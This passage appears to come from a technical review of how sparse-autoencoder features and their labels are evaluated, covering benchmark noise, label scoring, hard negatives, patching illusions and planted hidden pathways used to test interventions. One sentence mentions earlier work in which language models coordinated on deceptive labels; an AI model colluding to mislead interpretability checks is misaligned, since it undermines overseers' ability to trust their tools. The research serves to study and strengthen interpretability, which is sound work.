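*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, October 2026) gives a more optimistic picture. It proposes that a language model builds its representations from a fixed set of basic features, called atoms, and that each activation is a sum of at most $K$ atoms out of a very large total. On this theory, SAEs differ from one another mainly because each has room for only some of the atoms.

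Their first theorem covers dictionaries that rebuild every activation exactly. No other such dictionary can use fewer than $K$ features per activation, and any with fewer entries than there are atoms must sometimes use at least $2K$. The theorem relies on the strong assumption that every combination of $K$ atoms occurs, at freely varying strengths. The film and gadget reviews violate this assumption because none combines both topics and every feature has a strength of exactly 1. The theorem therefore does not rule out such failures in a real model unless the model's features combine as freely as the theorem assumes.

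The second theorem covers SAEs that are too small to hold all the atoms. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs that contain atom $i$, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares for all atoms beyond the $m$ most common. An SAE with $m$ latents, suitable sparsity and a loss near the best possible will recover atom $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where $C$ is a constant. So a small SAE should find the most common atoms, and a larger one should find the same atoms and some rarer ones. The theory predicts that many features will persist as SAEs grow and that SAEs trained on different texts will share the features common in both. It also predicts that large SAEs will recover general features and their special cases side by side.

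Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers for uses such as search. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 90 million texts. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73% of the directions for one model and 69% for the other had a match in every larger SAE, again with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. When the team matched features by when they fired instead of by direction, the figures were 60% and 66%.

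SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. Dictionaries from principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that finds the directions along which data vary most, typically shared about 1% and never more than 15%. Similarity between the collections therefore cannot easily explain the overlap between SAEs.

The third prediction is relevant to splitting and absorption. In one SAE family, a latent for words starting with "a" became less accurate as the dictionary grew, because more specific latents activated in its place on some of those words. Its accuracy recovered in the largest dictionaries. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest ones. This suggests that splitting may come largely from overly strict sparsity limits, in which case designers could reduce it.

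The results support the theory only in a general way, because the theory does not predict a specific figure such as 70%. For example, if the frequency of atoms falls with the square of their rank, the theorem guarantees recovery of a number of atoms proportional to $\sqrt{m}$. For an SAE with 4,096 latents, that is 64 times an unknown constant. Peng and colleagues recovered far more atoms than this in simulations and regard the bound as loose. It is also unclear how well results from embedding models carry over to models that generate text token by token.

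The findings conflict less with the work on repeated training than they first appear to. Peng and colleagues mainly varied the size of the SAE and its data, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues varied the random start. Both found many features that kept recurring, and these tended to be the more common ones. An explanation based on a common, repeatedly recovered feature is therefore better supported than one based on a rare feature from a single SAE.

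### How much of a benchmark score is noise

Comparisons between SAEs also depend on how precise the scores are. SAEBench includes sparse probing, RAVEL, label quality and two scores based on removing latents, TPP and SCR. It also includes sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. Chanin measured the noise in these scores on real models, in the same audit that checked some of them on artificial data. Chanin ran every test five times on one Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents, changing only the test's random seed, so any difference in a test's score between runs was noise.

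Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the five scores. If someone tests two SAEs once each, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. Five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$, so the usual multiplier for 95% confidence rises from 1.96 to 2.78. The smallest reliable difference is then

$$2.78 \times s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
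|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Label quality | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

At TPP's usual setting of 10 latents, the smallest reliable difference is about 0.04, which is larger than the average score (0.025). Averaging several runs of each SAE lowers this threshold. With three runs, the multiplier falls from 3.93 to about 2.3 by Chanin's formula, although the paper gives roughly 1.6.

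This noise also affects the null tests. The fully trained SAE and the Frozen Decoder differed by 0.029 on sparse probing, less than the 0.035 needed to tell two single runs apart. Random baselines may look competitive partly because the test is too imprecise to show the difference.

The work of Gerasimov and colleagues provides an example of a published gain that is too small to trust. They pooled the features from many training runs, built a new SAE from those that reappeared most often, and compared it with a standard one on SAEBench. Its sparse probing score was 0.673 against 0.656, a gain of 0.017. For a GPT-2 SAE, Chanin found a standard deviation of 0.006 on this test, so the smallest reliable difference is

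$$3.93 \times 0.006 \approx 0.024$$

The gain is below that threshold and could easily be noise. Gerasimov and colleagues claim only a slight improvement, and their main conclusion does not depend on it. Their gain in label quality is less likely to be noise, because it rose by 0.032, from 0.818 to 0.850, well above the threshold of about 0.012. Both thresholds are approximate, because Chanin measured a different GPT-2 SAE and the two teams used different language models to write and test labels.

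Chanin also tracked scores as SAEs trained, because a precise score can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and tested them at 28 points during training. Most scores rose, as they should if training improves an SAE. TPP and SCR, however, fell for all four SAEs when the tests removed 50 or more latents. At the usual setting of 10, TPP rose, but SCR still fell for two of the four. Training could conceivably have made the SAEs worse, since it also encourages absorption, but SCR also ranked SAEs in nearly the reverse of the correct order on artificial data when it removed 500 latents. Chanin recommends against using either score.

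The hardest test was to distinguish SAEs that differ only slightly, which designers usually need to do. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, with three random starts for each, and calculated how much of the variation in each of 34 scores came from the setting and how much from the random start or when the test was run. The setting accounted for more than 20% of the variation in only seven scores, a level that pure noise would reach less than once in a thousand times. Four of the seven were basic measures such as reconstruction error and the share of latents that ever fire. The other three were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and the overall RAVEL score.

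Some of the remaining 27 scores may have failed to separate the four versions because the versions were about equally good. But the scores also ranked the versions inconsistently. The average rank correlation between scores was only 0.08, compared with 0.44 in the earlier experiment, where the four SAEs differed much more in design.

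## Tests of whether a label predicts when a feature fires

Benchmark scores describe a whole dictionary, but someone using an explanation usually relies on a few labels and needs to know whether those are right. A label such as "refund request" is a hypothesis about when a feature fires, and researchers test it on text that was not used to write it. One language model, the labeller, writes the label. Another, the scorer, reads the label and predicts which new passages will make the feature fire. Researchers then run the passages through the model being explained and its SAE to check the predictions.

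Heap and colleagues found that labels can pass such tests even for models with random weights. Passing also does not show that the model uses the feature.

### Simulation, detection and synthesised inputs

In 2024 the research group EleutherAI compared several ways to score a label. In simulation, the oldest method, the scorer uses the label to predict how strongly the feature fires on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. In detection, the scorer decides only whether the feature fires anywhere in a passage. Detection costs an estimated $125 per million features, compared with $4,700 for simulation with the same small scorer. In a variant called fuzzing, the scorer sees a passage with some words highlighted and decides whether those are the words the feature fires on.

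In tests on synthesised inputs, a language model writes new passages to fit the label, and researchers check whether the feature fires on them.

These tests catch different mistakes. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but it can still do well in simulation and detection because few random passages contain "stop" in any other setting. A synthesised passage about a bus stop would expose the mistake. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. It passes the test on synthesised inputs because the feature fires on every passage that fits the label, but detection reveals the mistake on passages that contain "won't stop".

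*SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a label that was too broad. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features, labelled one feature as web development instructions. Passages written to fit that label never made the feature fire, but passages about the programming language Dart made it fire very strongly.

Tests that measure only whether a feature fires cannot check what a label implies about how strongly it fires. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) shows this with 80 artificial features, each with a high, a middle and a zero level of activation. Each feature had a correct label and a false one that swapped the high and middle levels. Yes-or-no and fuzzing-style scores ranked the correct label higher for at most 22 features. A score based on coarse levels of strength did so for 67, and the paper's own method did so for all 80.

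### How a label can be 90% accurate and mostly wrong

Suppose a feature fires on 100 of 10,000 passages. Using the label, a scorer flags 200 passages, 80 of them correctly.

| | Feature fires | Feature does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer flags the passage | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Scorer does not flag it | 20 | 9,780 | 9,800 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The label's recall is the share of firing passages that the scorer flags, and its precision is the share of flagged passages on which the feature really fires:

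$$\text{recall} = \frac{80}{100} = 0.8 \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{80}{200} = 0.4$$

Most detection tests do not use passages in their natural proportions. They use similar numbers of firing and non-firing passages, because firing is rare. With equal numbers, the expected accuracy is the average of the scorer's success on each:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{80}{100} + \frac{9{,}780}{9{,}900}\right) \approx 0.89$$

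So the same label has an accuracy of about 0.9 on a balanced test, but about 60% of the passages it picks out in ordinary text are false alarms. These barely affect the balanced score because they make up only 1.2% of the non-firing passages. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), which attributes most of the variance in label scores to choices in the testing procedure, used 10 random non-firing sentences per feature. In this example, a sample of that size would contain no false alarms 89% of the time.

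The remedy is to use hard negatives, passages that resemble the firing ones but do not make the feature fire. Suppose all 120 false alarms come from 240 passages on closely related subjects. If a test draws its negatives from those 240, the scorer misclassifies half of them, and balanced accuracy falls from 0.89 to 0.65.

Researchers find hard negatives in several ways. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, search for non-firing sentences that are similar to the firing ones. They argue that automatic labels tend to be too broad and to overlook features with several meanings, so they write each label as a set of components and refine it through a branching series of revisions. Both changes improved the labels, and the similar non-firing sentences exposed biases in existing methods. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*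 (2026) uses as hard negatives up to 50 passages per feature on which another feature with a similar direction fires. It also has two language models score each other's labels.

A language model can also write the hard negatives. In *From Input to Output* (2026), Liu, Li and colleagues have a model write passages that should make the feature fire and near misses that should not. Their score is the harmonic mean of the two success rates, so a high score requires both rates to be high. On 100 Gemma-2-2B features, their labelling agent, DAFI, scored 91.4%. *SAGE* (2025), an earlier agent that tests several candidate labels against real activations, scored 78.3%. The comparison favours DAFI because it revises its labels using feedback from this same score.

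### Careful labels can score worse

A label can also score lower on detection because it is thorough. In *automating interpretability with agents 2*, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked 50 labels written by Delphi, EleutherAI's widely used labelling software, for an SAE on Gemma-2-2B. They judged 19 (38%) to be failures. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the input when the feature was about the model's next word, two were factually wrong and three were hard to read.

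Interpretability researchers then labeled 27 features by hand, using tools to try out new text and to steer the model. Their labels scored 58% in detection, compared with 85% for Delphi's. One human label described a feature that fires on "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. Delphi's label for the same feature, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%.

Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the human labels were more accurate but harder for a scorer to apply. Strong firings often look consistent, but the weaker ones, over 98% of the total, are much noisier, so a label that covers both needs qualifications. However, Parkhamchuk and Payne chose the criteria by which they judged the human labels better, and their scorer was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which may handle qualifications badly. Still, the gap on the "so far" feature is a reason not to choose between labels on detection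 scores alone. Their own labelling agent drifted towards Delphi's style because that style scored well.

### Supposed reasoning features

Ma and Sojoudi, with other colleagues, later applied falsification to a more ambitious label, "reasoning". Several research groups had looked for such features by comparing a model's step-by-step solutions with ordinary text and picking the features that fired more on the solutions. But the solutions also contain many stock words, such as "wait" and "therefore", so this method would pick features that fire on those words too.

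Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, give a theoretical reason to expect features of this kind. They treat the activation for a piece of reasoning as a fixed cue plus a part that varies with wording and approach:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

Here $v_1$ is the direction of the cue, the word "wait", and $g$ is random variation spread over many other directions, all perpendicular to the cue and to one another. With a sparsity penalty of $\lambda$ and a perfect dictionary, the SAE's best code shrinks every coordinate by $\lambda/2$ and sets to zero any that is smaller than that. If $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.4$ and there are 100 directions of variation, the cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8. The other coordinates have a typical size of 0.1, below the cutoff of 0.2, so the code loses about 99% of the squared length of the variation, and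 with it most of what differs between one line of reasoning and another.

For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the researchers took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from web text. They inserted a few of the words or phrases that most activate each feature into ordinary text, and 45% to 90% of the features in each combination became more active. That range includes small effects, where activation rose by an average of only 0.2 standard deviations, and it counts each feature's strongest result from several ways of inserting the words. In the 14 combinations reported most fully, 23 to 66 of the 100 features showed a large effect.

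The study examined 248 of the features that did not respond to inserted words. Gemini 3 Pro proposed what each one detected and wrote two kinds of counterexample in up to ten rounds. Passages without reasoning had to raise the feature above half its highest activation, and paraphrases of real reasoning had to keep it below a twentieth of its highest activation. Many features responded to openers such as "Let's break down" or textbook phrases such as "We are given". The procedure classified none of the 248 as a genuine reasoning feature.

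This is strong evidence that firing more on reasoning text is not enough to justify labelling a feature "reasoning". It is weaker evidence that no reasoning features exist. Every feature failed, so we don't know whether a real reasoning feature would pass the test, and a capable model with ten attempts can probably find exceptions to most broad labels. Ma, Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that reasoning may be spread over many features, in which case a search for single features would miss it.

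### Features that stay silent when they should fire

The worked example also shows how well the feature detects the labelled concept. The 200 flagged passages fit the label, but the feature fired on only 80 of them, so someone using it as a detector would miss 60% of the cases. The label may be too broad. The feature may instead have silent exceptions like those absorption produces, in which case no simple label would fit it well.

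Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separate these causes by leaving out the label. They show a language model 15 passages that make a feature fire and ask for 10 new ones like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages on which it fires. They tested 2,061 features from a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents. Most had high sensitivity, but of the 1,347 features with a label score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 of those fired on a fifth or fewer.

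Poor imitation by the language model does not explain the failures. Human judges who did not know where each passage came from rated 79% of the passages that had failed to fire a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples. But the 2,061 features were not a typical sample, because Tian and colleagues had started with 10,000 and dropped those that fired too rarely or stopped firing when the example passages were shortened.

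Rare features may be less reliable than common ones. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often a feature that fired on a text also fired on a paraphrase. For rare features (those that fire on 0.5% to 5% of activations), this rate fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as the number of latents allowed to fire at once rose from 32 to 128, while reconstruction improved.

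In a TopK SAE, a small change of wording can push a latent below the cutoff for the top $k$. Latents closest to the cutoff stopped firing in 94% of paraphrases, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it. Adding a training term that penalises these changes in rank raised the sensitivity of rare features by about 9 percentage points. Some cases where a latent stops firing may be correct, since a feature for a particular word should not fire when a paraphrase removes that word.

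The two teams got different results for dictionary width. Tian and colleagues found that across seven types of SAE, wider ones had lower average sensitivity. Huang and colleagues found that width had almost no effect once they held the number of active latents fixed, but their largest dictionary had 12,288 latents, while Tian and colleagues' largest had a million.

### Scoring a feature without a label

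A low label score can come from a bad feature or a bad label. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, test the feature without using a label. They show a judge five short passages, four that make the feature fire and one that does not, and ask for the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. If the four have something recognisable in common, the judge should find the odd one out, even if the pattern is hard to put into words.

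The two researchers did the task themselves for 105 latents from SAEs on a small language model and averaged 64% accuracy. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. Accuracy was highest, at 78%, when the four passages came from the strongest firings. Language models can do the judging instead, since Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.83.

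Ordinary detection scores, which depend on a label, had a correlation of 0.48 with the human results, compared with 0.77 for fuzzing. Detection therefore seems to be a poor guide to whether a feature is coherent, although it is one of the most common tests. The intruder test is also limited because the odd passage is a random one that fires other latents, so it may be easy to spot for reasons unrelated to the feature's exact boundary. The test can still help locate a fault when combined with a label score. If a judge can spot the intruder but a scorer cannot use the label, the label is more likely than the feature to be the problem.

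### Features that mean one thing on the way in and another on the way out

A label can predict firing perfectly and still mislead about what the feature does. EleutherAI describes a feature that fired on assorted function words and punctuation, in no pattern its labeller could find. The feature's direction made "her", "she" and "herself" more likely as the next word, a clear role that no description of the input would capture. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced a score for the effect of intervening on a feature, and found that it could explain features that existing methods missed.

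Liu and colleagues measured how often the inputs that fire a feature differ in meaning from the words it promotes. They kept 215 of 250 features, those for which DAFI had found well-supported descriptions of both. The two descriptions had the same meaning for only 29.3% of these features. For 63.7%, the meanings were different but related, as with a feature that fires on tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. For the remaining 7%, no connection was established, as with a feature that fires on the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst".

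The exact shares depend on how the judges distinguished a single meaning from two related ones. Liu and colleagues count a feature that fires on construction materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone" as having a single meaning, though this case is not obviously different from tourism and Malibu. Even related pairs matter to someone who wants to intervene, because amplifying the tourism feature to make a model discuss travel policy might produce a list of resorts.

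### DECODE and the use of agreement as evidence

Most of these methods use one language model to check another. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also involves people. Its system collects labels from three models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) and scores each label by detection, fuzzing and a comparison of word meanings. Since there are no correct labels to compare against, it uses agreement between the models as a proxy for correctness. It splits the labels into phrases and groups similar ones. A phrase gets full credit if all three models produced something similar, half if two did and none if only one did.

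An expert then uses the agreement, the scores and 20 example passages per feature to assign one of five categories:

| Category | Finding | Source of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Well-explained | The labels match what the firing passages share | None |
| Missed syntax | The labels omit a shared spelling or word form | Label |
| Missed context | The labels omit a shared topic or tone | Label |
| Noisy activation | The firing passages share no clear pattern | Feature |
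| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | Feature |

The categories matter because a better labeller can fix a missed pattern, but a noisy feature calls for a better SAE. Tests that examine one feature at a time cannot detect incoherent splitting. For example, an expert noticed an arbitrary split between two accurately labelled features: one fired on words beginning with "sta" except "state", and the other fired only on "state".

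Three experts each spent about two hours on an SAE with 16,384 features for Gemma-2-9B. Each gave final categories to between 85 and 106 features by hand, and a simple classifier extended their judgments to the rest. In all three sets of results, about half the features fell in the well-explained category and 43% to 46% in noisy activation. If these results are right, better labelling would fix few of the failures.

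The extended judgments are not very reliable, however. Kim and colleagues built a reference set of 233 features, which one of them judged with help from Claude Opus 4.8, and measured agreement with it by the average F1 over the five categories. The experts' judgments scored 0.60 to 0.65 and the classifier's only 0.23 to 0.29. Pooling all three experts gave 0.62, against 0.36 for a rule based on scores alone. That rule called 58% of the noisy features well-explained, but it was lenient, accepting an average label score above 0.35 when guessing would give 0.5.

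Agreement between labellers is informative only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three labellers are each wrong about 20% of features. If their errors are independent, they are all right about 51% of features and all wrong about 0.8%, so at most 1.5% of unanimous labels are wrong. Now suppose each labeller is still wrong about 20% of features, but half of those errors come from a blind spot that all three share. They then give the same wrong label to 10% of features, and about 14% of unanimous labels are wrong.

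The three labellers probably share blind spots. They all work from text on which the feature fires, so they can all miss a feature whose main role is to promote certain words. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they examined were of this type, and found that every automated method they tried mislabelled them. Kim and colleagues recognise that labellers may share biases and added the three scores for that reason, but the scores don't offer much protection. They all test labels on random negatives or random words, so a label that is too broad can pass all three. Llama also serves as both labeller and scorer. Kim and colleagues mention earlier work in which language models coordinated on deceptive labels.

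People can also adopt the labellers' error. One expert read the labellers' shared phrases before the example passages and later had to reverse three judgments. The two who read the passages first did not have this problem. Another expert asked to be able to enter new text and see whether the feature fired. That would help more than adding a fourth labeller, because the model's response to new text does not depend on the labellers' interpretations.

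### The same tests on plain neurons

If so many failures come from the SAE, researchers could label the model's own neurons instead. Tigges and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, tried this in November 2026 on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Research agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description, which the researchers then tested in the three ways used for SAE labels. In detection, accuracy against random text was 95%. In simulation, a judge predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Ablating the neuron damages the model's predictions, and using the simulated values repaired 73% of the repairable damage. In the test with synthesised inputs, the judge wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

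The simulation result is unusually informative because it gives most weight to the firings that affect the model's output. Strong firings seem to account for most of that effect. When the team set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%.

Cammarata, a co-author of that study, argues from results like these that learned dictionaries may be unnecessary. If neurons are readable, a dictionary only adds errors. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the improvement since then to better tools and newer models. Tian and colleagues note another advantage of using neurons. A neuron is part of the model, so a mismatch between a neuron and its description is a fault in the description, whereas a mismatch between an SAE latent and its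 description may come from the SAE.

The label tests are not yet conclusive. An accuracy of 95% against random text has the same weakness as the 0.9 in the worked example. If the judge is equally accurate on firing and non-firing passages, and a neuron fires strongly on 1% of passages, then only about 16% of the passages the judge flags will make it fire strongly. The text that produced record activations shows that a description includes something the neuron responds to, but not that the neuron responds to nothing else. Cammarata also concedes that the share of neurons with one main function depends on how many weak firings are included and what counts as a single thing. Using neurons avoids the errors that come from training a dictionary, but their descriptions still need to be tested on hard negatives and weaker firings.

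## Intervention tests of whether the model uses a feature

Label tests cannot show whether the model uses a feature, so researchers also change the feature while the model runs and check whether the output changes. This test can produce false positives, where changing a feature the model does not use alters the output, and false negatives, where changing a feature the model does use has no effect on the output.

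### Ablation, patching and steering

The researcher runs the model on a prompt up to the SAE's layer, takes the activation $h$ and computes its latents $z$. They then change $z$ to $z'$, replace $h$ with an edited activation $h'$ and run the remaining layers. The effect of the edit is the difference between the new and original outputs. Researchers often measure it in logits, the scores a model gives possible next tokens before converting the scores to probabilities.

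There are three common ways to choose the new value:

- **Ablation** sets the latent to zero, or to its average over a set of reference prompts.
- **Patching** copies the value from a run on another prompt. For example, a researcher might store part of an activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in" and insert it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the stored part can change which city it names.
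- **Steering** adds a multiple of the feature's direction, whether or not the latent is firing. A common choice is $\alpha\, m_j\, d_j$, where $m_j$ is the latent's highest recorded value and $\alpha$ sets the strength.

### Keeping reconstruction damage out of the result

The obvious way to put the edit back into the model is to decode $z'$. Let $D$ be the matrix whose columns are the feature directions, $b$ the decoder's offset and $e$ the residual, so that $h = b + Dz + e$. Decoding the edited latents then gives

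$$b + Dz' = h + D(z' - z) - e$$

The model receives the intended edit but also loses the residual, so the measured effect mixes the two changes. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend an error-preserving edit, which keeps the residual:

$$h' = h + D(z' - z)$$

Suppose a model's logit for "positive" is 2.0 higher than its logit for "negative". Replacing the activation with the SAE's unedited reconstruction reduces this gap to 1.4, and also removing the "sentiment" latent reduces it to 1.3. Comparing 2.0 with 1.3 would attribute a drop of 0.7 to the latent, but 0.6 of that drop came from the reconstruction. A drop this large from reconstruction alone is plausible because the residual can be much larger than the contribution of one latent. The fully trained Gemma-2-2B SAEs in the null tests had an explained variance of 0.85, which leaves 15% of the variance in the residual.

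### Controls

An error-preserving edit can still change the output for reasons unrelated to the feature's meaning. Researchers use several controls to rule these out.

A null edit sets $z' = z$. If the residual is kept, the edit returns the original activation exactly, so any change in the output indicates a fault in the code. A null edit that drops the residual measures only the damage caused by reconstruction.

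Making an edit of equal size in a random direction tests whether any edit of that size would have the same effect. This test is easy to pass because, in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 with any particular direction that a later layer uses. A stricter test is to make an equal-sized edit to another latent that is active on the same prompt.

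Using naturally occurring values guards against pushing a feature far beyond the values it reaches on real text. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments that multiplied feature values by up to 15. But natural values can still combine into an unnatural activation. If a model's activations fill a disc of radius 1, taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. Grant and colleagues compared natural and altered activations for three common methods, including replacement by an SAE's reconstruction, and found that all three shifted activations away from the natural distribution.

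Such a shift is harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore it, but misleading if it activates a part of the network that natural inputs leave inactive. Grant and colleagues constructed a small network in which adding the average difference between two classes to an input of class B makes the network classify it as class A. For one of the two class B inputs, the whole effect comes from a unit that is zero on every natural input. An edit can also appear harmless in one context and change the answer in another, so Grant and colleagues advise testing several contexts and reporting how far the edited activations diverge.

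Finally, researchers check for side effects. If ablating a "sentiment" latent also ruins the model's grammar, the latent is not specific to sentiment. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that the effect on sentiment may still be real.

### The patching illusion

The earlier three-number example, in which an edit changed the verdict through a normally inactive route, follows *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023). Makelov and colleagues patched along single directions, which need not come from an SAE. For a direction $v$ of length 1, patching from prompt A into prompt B changes B's activation to

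$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

Suppose a component of the model produces two numbers. The first is 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read the second, but it stays at 0 on real reviews. The model's actual sentiment signal travels by another route, outside this component. Now patch from a positive review, (1, 0), into a negative one, (−1, 0), along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The values of $v \cdot h$ are $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$, which differ by $\sqrt{2}$, so

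$$h_B' = (-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1)$$

The second number is now 1, later layers read it, and the verdict can change.

Two further patches show the problem. Copying the whole activation gives (1, 0), so the second number stays at 0 and the verdict doesn't change. Copying only the second number also has no effect, because it is 0 in both reviews.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads (the separate units of an attention module) in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and that heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 contributed little.

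They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. They trained one direction in the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream just after it, then tested both on sentences with new names and templates. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100% means the average preference disappears.

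| What they patched | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a component that doesn't change the MLP's output, while the residual-stream direction kept its effect in both checks. An MLP can contain many misleading directions. In GPT-2 Small, the MLP's output matrix maps at least 2,304 of its 3,072 input dimensions to zero. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

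### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, rejected the term "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these directions as facts about how networks represent information.

Their main argument uses a small network from the original paper, which turns an input $x$ into $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second number plus the third. Both sides agree that the third number carries the signal. Its direction is (0, 0, 1), and the part of that direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that part alone keeps only 20% of the effect. If the input is 1 and the patch comes from an input of 5, the output is 1.8 instead of 5. The check therefore seems to reject a faithful direction.

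However, the 20% figure holds only if the shortened direction isn't rescaled. Rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, restores the full output of 5. The misleading direction also passes the check after rescaling, because the output depends on only one direction in this network. The example therefore shows that the check can fail to separate faithful directions from misleading ones, but not that it wrongly rejects faithful ones.

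Wu and colleagues also question the experimental evidence. The MLP patch changed the model's answer in only about 4% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They point out that a patch could halve the model's preference without changing any answers, for instance by moving a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components usually share a signal, so three effects of this size would together change the answer. Wu and colleagues have a stronger case against a second experiment, on factual recall, which trained each direction on a single pair of facts. A direction trained that way may not work for any other fact, so it needs to be tested on held-out examples.

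Both sides conclude that the layer 8 MLP carries little information about name position, but they disagree about whether the patch's partial success would mislead a careful researcher. The best protection in this case was to patch the whole activation, which the reply's counterexample does not address. This check is not conclusive, because a component could contain two real signals that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is mathematically equivalent, but consider it implausible for the many MLP layers where they expect to find such directions.

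### Testing for false successes with planted pathways

Nobody knows which edits to a real model succeed for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore planted hidden pathways in four language models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt unless an edit activated them, so the unedited models behaved as before. Liu and Chen could tell which of 1.4 million edits had depended on the pathways by switching the pathways off. The main tasks were choosing between "he" and "she" and making a verb agree with its subject.

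Measuring how close an edited activation was to natural ones did not identify the false successes. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures had AUCs of 0.21 to 0.46, which means that false successes tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were.

A test on later neurons worked better. It records the range of values that each of these neurons takes on natural prompts with the same answer, repeats the edit while holding every neuron within its range, and measures how much of the decision disappears. Its AUC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed neurons outside their usual ranges. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

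Methods that search for a successful edit are especially vulnerable. When the more detectable kind of planted pathway was present, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on it. On GPT-2, a training penalty for unnatural downstream activity reduced this share from nearly all to under 5%.

False successes that rely on neurons outside their usual ranges seem to be rare in unmodified models. At most 0.8% of successful standard edits relied on such neurons. The rate was higher for a restricted DAS search in Qwen2.5-7B, which could not use the ordinary DAS direction or the strongest directions of variation. Of its 154 successes on verb agreement, 49 (about 32%) relied on out-of-range neurons. In models with planted pathways, however, the same criterion detected 80% to 94% of the false successes that pushed neurons out of range but at most 2.6% of the others. The low rates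 are therefore little evidence that unmodified models lack pathways that use unusual combinations of in-range activations.

Liu and Chen did not edit SAE latents. Editing them should produce fewer false successes than DAS, because SAE training does not reward a direction for changing the model's output. However, a researcher who tries thousands of latents and keeps the one with the largest effect is also searching for a successful edit.

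### When a feature in use looks unnecessary

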